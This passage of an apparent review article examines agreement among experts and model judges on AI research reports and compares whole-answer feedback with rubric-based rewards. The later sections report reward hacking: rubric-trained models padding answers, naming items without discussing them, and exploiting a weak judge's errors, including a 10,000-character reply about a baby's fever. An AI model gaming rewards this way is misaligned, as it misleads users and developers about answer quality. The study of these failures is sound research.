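The 55.0 percent figure also counts a tie from one expert and a slight preference for report A from the other as full disagreement, just as if they had chosen opposite winners. One remedy is to give half credit when only one of the two calls a tie. Agreement would then be between 55.0 percent, if the experts chose opposite winners in every disagreement, and 77.5 percent, if one of them called a tie in every disagreement.

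*MindTailor*, a 2026 study of emotional-support replies, shows how much the handling of ties can affect measured agreement. Two model judges gave the same verdict 66 percent of the time when ties counted as a verdict, and 82 percent of the time when the researchers left out every comparison that either judge had called a tie.

### Ranking systems and ranking single reports

The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues tested uses a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score each report on four criteria:

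- completeness, the share of points on a checklist that the report covers (the paper calls this answer recall)
- relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The overall score is the average of the four. The researchers counted two scores as tied if the difference between them was within a cutoff, which they set so that the model gave ties about as often as the experts did.

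The overall scores matched an expert's verdict on 51.6 percent of pairs, almost as often as the experts matched each other. Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.25 for single reports. It was 0.40 when the researchers ranked the systems by their average scores.

As with clause verdicts, averaging cancels some of the random error. Suppose system A's reports are always half a point better than system B's on a 10-point scale, but each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a single question, A's report gets the higher score 57 percent of the time. Over 100 questions, A has the higher average score 96 percent of the time. In this study, each system had about 100 reports if the researchers sampled the systems evenly.

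Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias for or against one system. Over all the questions, 11 of the 15 pairs of systems were in the same order by expert judgment and by automated score. Three of the four reversals involved Elicit, which came second by automated score but fifth with the experts. The researchers had put all reports into a common format and suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse than its developers intended. Without Elicit, tau for systems rises to 0.70, but removing the system with the most disagreement would be expected to raise it.

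With only six systems, reversing a single pair changes tau by 0.13, so the gap between 0.25 and 0.40 is weak evidence by itself. Other benchmarks show a wider gap. In *DeepResearch Bench*, the automated judge agreed with experts on 71 percent of pairs of reports, but its average scores for the four systems correlated at 0.995 with the experts' averages. A much simpler judge, which only asked a model for a score, agreed on 59 percent of pairs and still reached a correlation of 0.989. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests reports that combine text and images, found the same pattern. A simple judge agreed with experts on 61 percent of pairs and reached a correlation of 0.93, while a more elaborate one reached 74 percent and 0.96.

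A high correlation between system averages is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell which of two reports is better. It may be enough for choosing a product, but a user deciding whether to trust a particular report needs a judgment of that report.

### Ratings on separate criteria

Hwang and colleagues next had experts rate each of three reports on the four criteria before ranking them overall. The experts marked irrelevant passages, scored completeness from 1 to 5, and checked five to eight central claims against the cited evidence. Rating and ranking the three reports took about 90 minutes, nearly twice as long as ranking alone.

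They did this for two sets of questions. For the first, the four computer scientists each chose five existing questions in or near their field. For the second, all five experts wrote five questions each on topics they knew very well, ideally from their own research. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each automated score agreed with the experts' overall preference and with their ratings on the same criterion.

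| Automated score | Chosen questions: preference | Chosen questions: same criterion | Own questions: preference | Own questions: same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 25.0 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Relevance | 31.7 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 54.7 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Average of all four | 65.0 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

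The automated completeness score agreed much better with the experts' completeness ratings than with overall preferences. Anyone who compared it only with overall preferences would conclude that it was useless. Some of the difference could come from ties, which are common on a 5-point scale, but tau was also higher with the completeness ratings, rising from 0.00 to 0.49 on the chosen questions and from 0.09 to 0.21 on the experts' own questions.

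Citation precision gained almost nothing, perhaps because the experts and the model had checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers judged 80 claims that the model had also judged. They agreed with the model 69 percent of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75 percent on whether a particular citation did. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because the researchers gave yes-or-no verdicts on single claims instead of comparing reports. In 85 percent of the disagreements about full support, the model judged the claim fully supported and the researcher did not.

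Asking experts whether a model's scores are reasonable is an easier test for the model than comparing its scores with ones the experts give independently. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people with research experience read the scores a model gave research reports on 254 criteria, along with its reasons, and called 97.5 percent of the scores reasonable. This doesn't show that they would have given similar scores themselves, because a 6 and an 8 might both seem reasonable to someone who has just read an argument for one of them.

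### Experts judging their own questions

The experts' overall preferences agreed with the automated judge's overall scores 65.0 percent of the time on questions the experts had chosen and 57.3 percent on questions they had written. Tau was 0.50 and 0.25, respectively. Agreement was lower where the experts had more expertise, although one might expect it to be higher if the judge is accurate. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model can stand in for a researcher from a neighboring field but not for a specialist in the exact topic.

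The samples are too small to show firmly that more expertise reduced agreement with the automated judge. The percentages correspond to 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. The two sets also differed in more than expertise, since the second had new questions, an extra expert, and a different system, Falcon, in place of Elicit. Elicit had caused much of the earlier disagreement, so replacing it should, if anything, have raised agreement. It is safer to conclude only that more expertise didn't improve agreement.

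Only one expert judged each question in these two sets, so the data can't show whether specialists agree with each other more than other experts do. A specialist might see errors that the model and a less specialized expert both miss. Specialists might also have firmer and more personal views about what belongs in a report on their subject.

Agreement on relevance was higher where experts had more expertise, at 54.7 percent on their own questions and 43.3 percent on the chosen ones. To find out why experts and the model disagreed, the researchers took 10 questions from each set and showed experts 151 passages where their relevance verdicts differed from the model's. They included the model's reasons where it had given any. The experts could keep their verdict, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective.

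The experts kept their own verdict only about 15 to 17 percent of the time in both sets. They switched to the model's verdict more often on questions near their field, and more often called the difference subjective on their own questions. A switch suggests that the expert had overlooked or misunderstood something, although a confident explanation can also persuade someone who was right. This resembles the test proposed earlier for Xu's experts. Missed points and differing standards both seem to contribute, in proportions that depend on how well the expert knows the topic.

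### What each expert valued

The experts also seemed to want different things from a report. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's overall rankings with that person's own ratings on the four criteria. One expert's preferences followed relevance and completeness most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. The experts differed, too, in how closely their preferences followed qualities outside the four criteria, such as organization and flow.

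The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to these personal standards rather than to random noise. That is plausible, but each computer scientist ranked reports for only 10 questions in this part of the study, and the mathematician for 5. With so few rankings, two people with identical standards could appear to weight the criteria differently because each made a few careless choices. The researchers could separate the two explanations by having each expert rank the same reports again some weeks later. If experts repeat their own rankings much more often than they match a colleague's, their standards differ.

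### Agreement in other benchmarks

Agreement was higher than 55.0 percent in several other benchmarks, including *DeepResearch Bench*, where it was 68.4 percent. More than 70 people with master's degrees and knowledge of the subject scored reports by four systems on 50 Chinese-language tasks, with three people per task. They gave each report an overall score instead of choosing between two reports, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores.

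For 13 of the 50 tasks, the reports' average scores differed by less than one would expect from the raters' disagreements alone. Du and colleagues excluded these tasks when they calculated how well the automated judge matched the experts within a task. Excluding them makes the comparison less noisy but also removes some of the reports that people found hardest to rank.

*OpenScholar* (2024) compared researchers' answers to questions about scientific literature with answers from GPT-4o and two versions of the OpenScholar system. Sixteen experts took about five minutes per comparison and agreed 68 percent of the time, or 70 percent under a looser rule for ties. Averaged over the three systems, they preferred the model's answer in 51 percent of comparisons and the researcher's in 38 percent, and judged 11 percent to be ties. At those rates, chance agreement is about 42 percent, so kappa is about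 0.45, compared with perhaps 0.30 for the reports that Hwang's experts ranked.

Spending more time on each comparison evidently doesn't guarantee more agreement. OpenScholar's experts may have agreed more because the answers they judged were shorter than full research reports. OpenScholar's answers were also at least twice as long as the human ones, so a shared preference for longer answers could have raised agreement.

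The highest percentage in Hwang and colleagues' comparison is 84 percent, for *ResearchQA* (2025), which tests answers to scholarly questions in 75 fields. Their table shows that the *ResearchQA* experts compared three systems, but it doesn't give the rule for handling ties. *MindTailor* shows that changing this rule alone can shift the result by 16 percentage points.

### Professional work in GDPval

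OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks, such as drafting a legal document or building a sales forecast, take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and could call a tie. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert's first look at a task took 109 minutes.

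The experts agreed 70.8 percent of the time, by this formula:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Here H₁ and H₂ are the two experts' verdicts, scored 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. If one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, the pair therefore gets half credit.

This means we can't tell whether GDPval's experts agreed more than the five who ranked research reports. GDPval's 70.8 percent lies within the range of 55.0 to 77.5 percent that half credit could give for the research reports. Half credit also raises chance agreement, from 36 to 52 percent when verdicts are split 40/40/20 as in the earlier illustration. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa is less directly applicable because their scores have an order, but weighted versions of kappa exist for ordered scores and would have made comparison easier.

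Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's. Chance alone would produce some of this difference. GPT-4o beat the human professional 12.5 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 39 percent of the time. Ignoring ties, two people who picked winners at random at those rates would agree 78 percent of the time about GPT-4o but only 52 percent of the time about GPT-5. Raw agreement can therefore fall as models approach professional quality, even if the experts are as careful as before.

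OpenAI also asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about 23 percent of these ratings, the reviewer said GPT-5's work was better. Reviewers could see the first expert's verdict, which may have discouraged some from disagreeing. In about 29 percent of the ratings, the reviewer called GPT-5's work bad or catastrophic. Many of the losses were therefore close, but a win-loss record doesn't distinguish them from serious failures.

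### When the systems are close in quality

Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems, using the same rankings:

| Systems compared | Between experts | Experts and automated scores |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three of the best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two of the best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| One strong, one average, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| One strong, one weak | 73.1% | 83.7% |

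Experts agreed with each other much more when one system was clearly better, and their agreement with the automated scores rose even faster. Including a weak system in a benchmark can therefore make its raters look more reliable. Each pair of systems was compared only about 40 times if the sampling was even, so the figures for any one pair could be off by about 15 points.

How close the compared reports are in quality doesn't explain all the differences in agreement between benchmarks. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* balanced its pairs by score to avoid trivial comparisons, but its experts still agreed 69.8 percent of the time. The number of systems doesn't explain all the differences either, since Hwang's table lists a kappa of 0.87 for DeepResearchGym, which compared seven systems.

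In several of these benchmarks, the automated judge agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other, but that doesn't make it a better judge than an expert. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of 10 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58 percent of the time, while the model agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time. If each expert independently sides with the prevailing opinion 70 percent of the time, two experts agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A judge that always sides with the prevailing opinion agrees with an expert 70 percent of the time. The model could therefore reach 68 percent just by making conventional choices, whether or not the prevailing opinion was right. With only 10 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its score runs from 54 to 80 percent, which includes the experts'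 58 percent, so the difference may be due to chance.

Studies would be easier to compare if each gave the frequency of ties between reports, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, and the agreement for each pair of systems. *CompareDR* (2026), a newer benchmark of research reports, does some of this. For 80 pairs of reports with human preferences, it counts ties as a separate verdict and gives kappa and confidence intervals alongside the automated judge's percentage agreement with people.

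## Training on feedback about parts of an answer

If raters miss errors when they judge a whole report, a developer could ask them about its parts and train the model on those verdicts instead. The argument for doing this has four steps:

1. Verdicts on whole outputs are noisy or biased, especially when the outputs are long.
2. Verdicts on parts, such as single sentences or single criteria, are more reliable.
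3. Added together, the verdicts on parts match what people want from the whole.
4. A model trained on the combined verdicts therefore gives better answers than one trained on whole-output verdicts.

The error rates for programs and arguments support the claim that verdicts on whole outputs are unreliable. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) finds a similar problem in reward models, which do markedly worse on long outputs. The evidence that people judge parts more reliably is mixed. LongEval's raters were accurate on simple planted errors, but averaging produced much of their apparent consistency. It is also uncertain whether ratings of the parts add up to a judgment of the whole, because the experts who rated research reports on four criteria also cared about other qualities. Training experiments directly test whether feedback on parts improves a model, but a model can improve for reasons unrelated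 to the raters, so a successful run doesn't prove the earlier claims.

### What raters marked in each answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that summarized books, collected both kinds of feedback from the same people in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They chose 15 crowd workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualifying task. The questions were factual but ambiguous, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two men held the office. Each question came with Wikipedia passages. T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, wrote the answers. Human-written answers to these questions average about 65 words, far shorter than a report.

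To give feedback on parts, a worker read one answer and marked three kinds of fault:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages
- facts that the Wikipedia passages contradict or don't support
- missing information, which counted against the answer as a whole

The worker then rewrote the answer to correct the faults. To give feedback on whole answers, workers compared four answers to the same question, which makes six pairs. They could call ties and had to consider every error they could find.

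Both tasks took about six minutes per question, but in that time a worker giving feedback on parts examined one answer in detail, while a worker comparing answers covered four.

Two workers marked faults in the same 300 answers. They often disagreed about exactly where a fault began and ended, so the researchers recorded faults by clause or by sentence. The kappas below are rough estimates based on how often workers marked each fault in the training data.

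| Verdict | Agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a clause is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 83% | 0.66 |
| Whether a sentence contains a factual error | 92% | at most 0.82 |
| Whether the answer is complete | 85% | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues say that workers agreed more on each of these than on the pairwise comparisons, but they give no figure for the comparisons. The study therefore offers only weak support for the claim that judgments of parts are more reliable. The kappa for completeness is about the same as when people who had read the books made overall choices between summaries of them.

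### Where each reward goes

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The relevance model gives every clause +1 or −1, the factuality model gives every sentence +1 or −1, and the completeness model gives the whole answer a single number. The reward for each token t is

r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ wₖ Rₖ(j) 1[t ends piece j] − β log(p(t) / p₀(t))

Here k stands for one of the three reward models and j for a piece of text that it scores. Rₖ(j) is the score, wₖ is the model's weight, and the bracketed term is 1 at the last token of the piece and 0 elsewhere. The final term is the usual drift penalty, with strength β, where p and p₀ are the token's probabilities under the current and starting models. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

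Suppose a three-sentence answer says that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, that the British government was a founding shareholder, and that Egypt nationalized the canal in 1956. Only the second sentence is false. If each sentence is a single relevant clause, the reward models make no mistakes, and the completeness score is 1, the rewards before the drift penalty are:

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
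|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1869 | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| British founding shareholder | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| Nationalized in 1956 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

The answer earns 1.7 in total. With a true second sentence it would earn 2.7, and only the second row would change.

In ordinary RLHF, the model would receive one score after the last word. Suppose that score were also 1.7, and would have been 2.7 without the error in the second sentence. The training method decides how strongly to reinforce a word by adding up the rewards from that word onward, giving less weight to later ones. The third sentence would then earn 1.7 instead of 2.7 because of the error in the second, whereas with separate rewards it earns 1.1 whether or not the second is true. These effects average out over many answers, but the model needs more training to learn which sentences lowered the score.

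Under this formula, a false sentence with two relevant clauses scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = +0.1, so when a model lacks the facts, guessing scores slightly higher than stopping. A true sentence of the same length scores 1.1, so the formula still rewards accuracy when the model is capable of it.

### Comparison with whole-answer preferences

Workers then compared answers from a model trained on feedback about parts with answers from one trained on whole-answer preferences. They judged 200 questions, with these results in percent:

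| | Parts better | Tie | Whole-answer preferences better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5 | 71 | 9.5 |
| Overall quality | 30.5 | 45 | 24.5 |

The completeness result, 39 wins to 19, is unlikely to be chance, but the overall result, 61 wins to 49, could easily be. Workers also marked fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive clauses in answers from the model trained on feedback about parts. Training on preferences also reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevance and repetition more common than before training.

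Training on feedback about parts therefore reduced the faults that the raters had marked, but training on whole-answer preferences did about as well on overall quality. This may be because overall verdicts are too noisy to show a modest improvement, as the first step of the argument implies, or because people didn't care much about the faults that the first kind of training removed.

The experiment doesn't isolate the reliability of the raters, because the two models also received their rewards at different points in the answer. A second experiment in the same paper suggests how much that matters. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue text without becoming toxic, and an automatic toxicity scorer supplied the reward. One version received a single reward of 1 − qₙ at the end, where qₙ is the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop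 in toxicity since the previous one. These rewards add up to

(q₀ − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂) + … + (qₙ₋₁ − qₙ) = q₀ − qₙ

where q₀ is the score before the first sentence. The two totals differ only by a constant, so the main difference is when the reward arrives. The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and took the most toxic. Its average score was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one final reward, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. Both versions used the same scorer, so more reliable judgments can't explain the gain. The researchers tuned the drift penalty separately for each version, which makes the comparison slightly less clean.

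Earlier rewards alone could therefore account for much of the improvement in question answering. Another training run that added up the three reward models' scores and gave the total only at the end of the answer would help to settle this. Comparing the resulting model with the one trained on preferences would show the effect of the feedback itself, and comparing it with the original model, which received rewards earlier, would show the effect of timing.

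Wu and colleagues give another argument that feedback on parts is reliable. Their completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9 percent of the time, while the preference model predicted the workers' overall choice 57.2 percent of the time. But a program built the completeness pairs by checking which passage sentences each answer shared with the worker's corrected version. Because a program applies its rule the same way every time, its labels should be easier to predict even if the workers were no more consistent.

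### Choosing the weights

When raters give feedback on parts of an answer, the developer, rather than each rater, decides how much a missing fact matters compared with a false one. Wu and colleagues fixed the factuality weight at 0.5 and searched for the other two weights between 0 and 0.5.

Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46 percent longer. It also raised the share of sentences that the factuality model accepted from 76 to 86 percent, and lowered the share of clauses that the relevance model accepted from 64 to 43 percent. Without the relevance model, answers contained long stretches copied from the passages, while removing the factuality model made them short and direct but often invented.

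The researchers present this as an advantage because a developer can produce a brief version for one audience and a thorough one for another. But the weights then reflect the developer's judgment of what readers want, and the feedback on parts doesn't show whether readers agree.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found a similar conflict. Penalizing unsupported claims taught models to say less, while rewarding them for covering a list of key points led to more unsupported claims. Combining rewards for support, coverage and relevance gave the best balance in their experiments.

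### Physicians' verdicts on single criteria

Three general kinds of fault can't cover everything a particular question requires. More recent work uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one question. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training with rubrics both alongside automatic checks of the final answer and where no such check exists.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies rubrics to 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria and gave each between −10 and +10 points. A model decides which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points.

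To check these decisions, 186 physicians gave 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many of the conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, so pairs agreed about 77.5 percent of the time. But the physicians judged the criterion met 77 percent of the time, so they would have agreed about 65 percent of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.37. Xu's experts, who chose between whole answers, had kappas of 0.40 to 0.65. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but narrowing the question evidently doesn't guarantee agreement, even among physicians.

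Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent depended on the particular case or on chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain and 13.4 percent where the medical evidence itself was unsettled. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas find that these categories account for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

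Agreement was somewhat higher in *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions, each about whether an answer to a Chinese medical question met one criterion. Agreement averaged 0.77 on a form of F1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. The physicians often disagreed about plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician may count an implied warning as meeting the criterion, while another requires the answer to state it.

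### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Other models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question with the help of a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of the trained model's answers met them. The simplest reward is a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

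Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

They also tried giving GPT-4o-mini the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted average. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, all four of these models learned from overall scores and differed only in what the judge had seen:

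| What the judge saw | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The rubric clearly helped when used as a guide to an overall judgment rather than as a set of separate verdicts. The importance labels didn't help. In a related test, a model trained without them scored 38.8 percent, and one trained with them scored 37.2 percent.

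This is good evidence that written criteria improve a model judge's scores, but not that they work better than human preferences, because none of the models were trained on human preferences. HealthBench is also a rubric test, so it favors models trained on rubrics. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the answers, which could have favored those models further. But the best rubric method also beat plain overall scores by a relative 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without these problems.

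### When the sum favors a worse answer

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The dosing formula gives 780 units, but correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria, using the formula and stating the safe dose. Three important criteria cover the reason for a partial correction, the steps of the calculation, and the patient's laboratory values. The rubric also has one optional criterion, about interpreting the results, and one pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3.

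An answer that meets every criterion except stating the safe dose scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81. A second answer gives the formula, the safe dose and the reason for it and avoids the pitfall, but omits the steps, the laboratory values and the interpretation. It scores 3.6 / 5.3, or 0.68. The first answer has the higher weighted average, although it doesn't tell the doctor how much to give.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether training exploits this weakness. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training didn't use, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The model that graded both was not the one that supplied the training rewards.

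| How the criteria counted in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separately, then added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separately, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| In groups, where every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| As one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum of the criteria raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters in response to just "My baby has a fever" and failed both physician criteria for the case. The researchers could see the incentive before training, because inserting the name of a relevant item into an answer without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

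Grouping the criteria helped, but using different weights didn't. In the bicarbonate example, a developer could put the formula, the dose, the reason and the pitfall in one group and the other three criteria in another. The answer without a dose would lose all the points for the first group and score 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32. The shorter answer would still score 0.68.

One overall score based on the same list of criteria did at least as well as grouping them. This is the clearest case in which a holistic judgment matched or beat separate verdicts, though the judge was a model and was given the criteria. Neither method brought appropriateness back to its level before training. Training the model to imitate example answers, without any reward, raised it to 66.3, so by that measure imitation made better use of this material than the rewards did. The drop in appropriateness also depended on the task,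 and in creative writing, adding up the criteria instead raised appropriateness by 16 points.

### What the criteria leave out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute a similar failure to the criteria themselves. In the rubrics they studied, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6 percent concerned errors or things to avoid. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain.

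Three strong models compared a model's answers from before and after it was trained on medical rubrics. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On 7-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

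This is indirect evidence against the claim that verdicts on parts add up to what people want. The judges were models, and without the rubric they gave holistic verdicts, the kind that advocates of decomposed feedback distrust. They might, for example, have penalized long answers too heavily. But the three judges came from different companies and agreed on the direction of each change. Results from the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* support the same conclusion, although a model applied those criteria too.

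The quality of the separate verdicts also mattered. When GPT-4o-mini supplied them, training increasingly exploited its mistakes. At first, all three strong models rejected 39 percent of the medical criteria it had newly accepted, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. A common mistake was accepting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. Such criteria are still compound judgments, and splitting them further would make them easier to check but add items to the sum.

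### Criteria that change during training

Several replies keep the separate criteria but make them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at every training step, so the list keeps changing. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites criteria and adjusts their weights in response to the model's errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that dropping criteria leaves their defects in place, and repairs the rubric before training.

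Any such repair needs a way to tell good rubrics from bad ones. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses people's choices between whole answers to train a model to write criteria. The model gets a reward of +1 if its criteria rank two answers as a person did and −1 if they don't, with a small bonus for the shortest list that succeeds. This ties the criteria to people's choices, unlike weights set by a developer. But if the people who made those choices preferred longer answers or overlooked false statements, the model learns to write criteria that reproduce the same mistakes.
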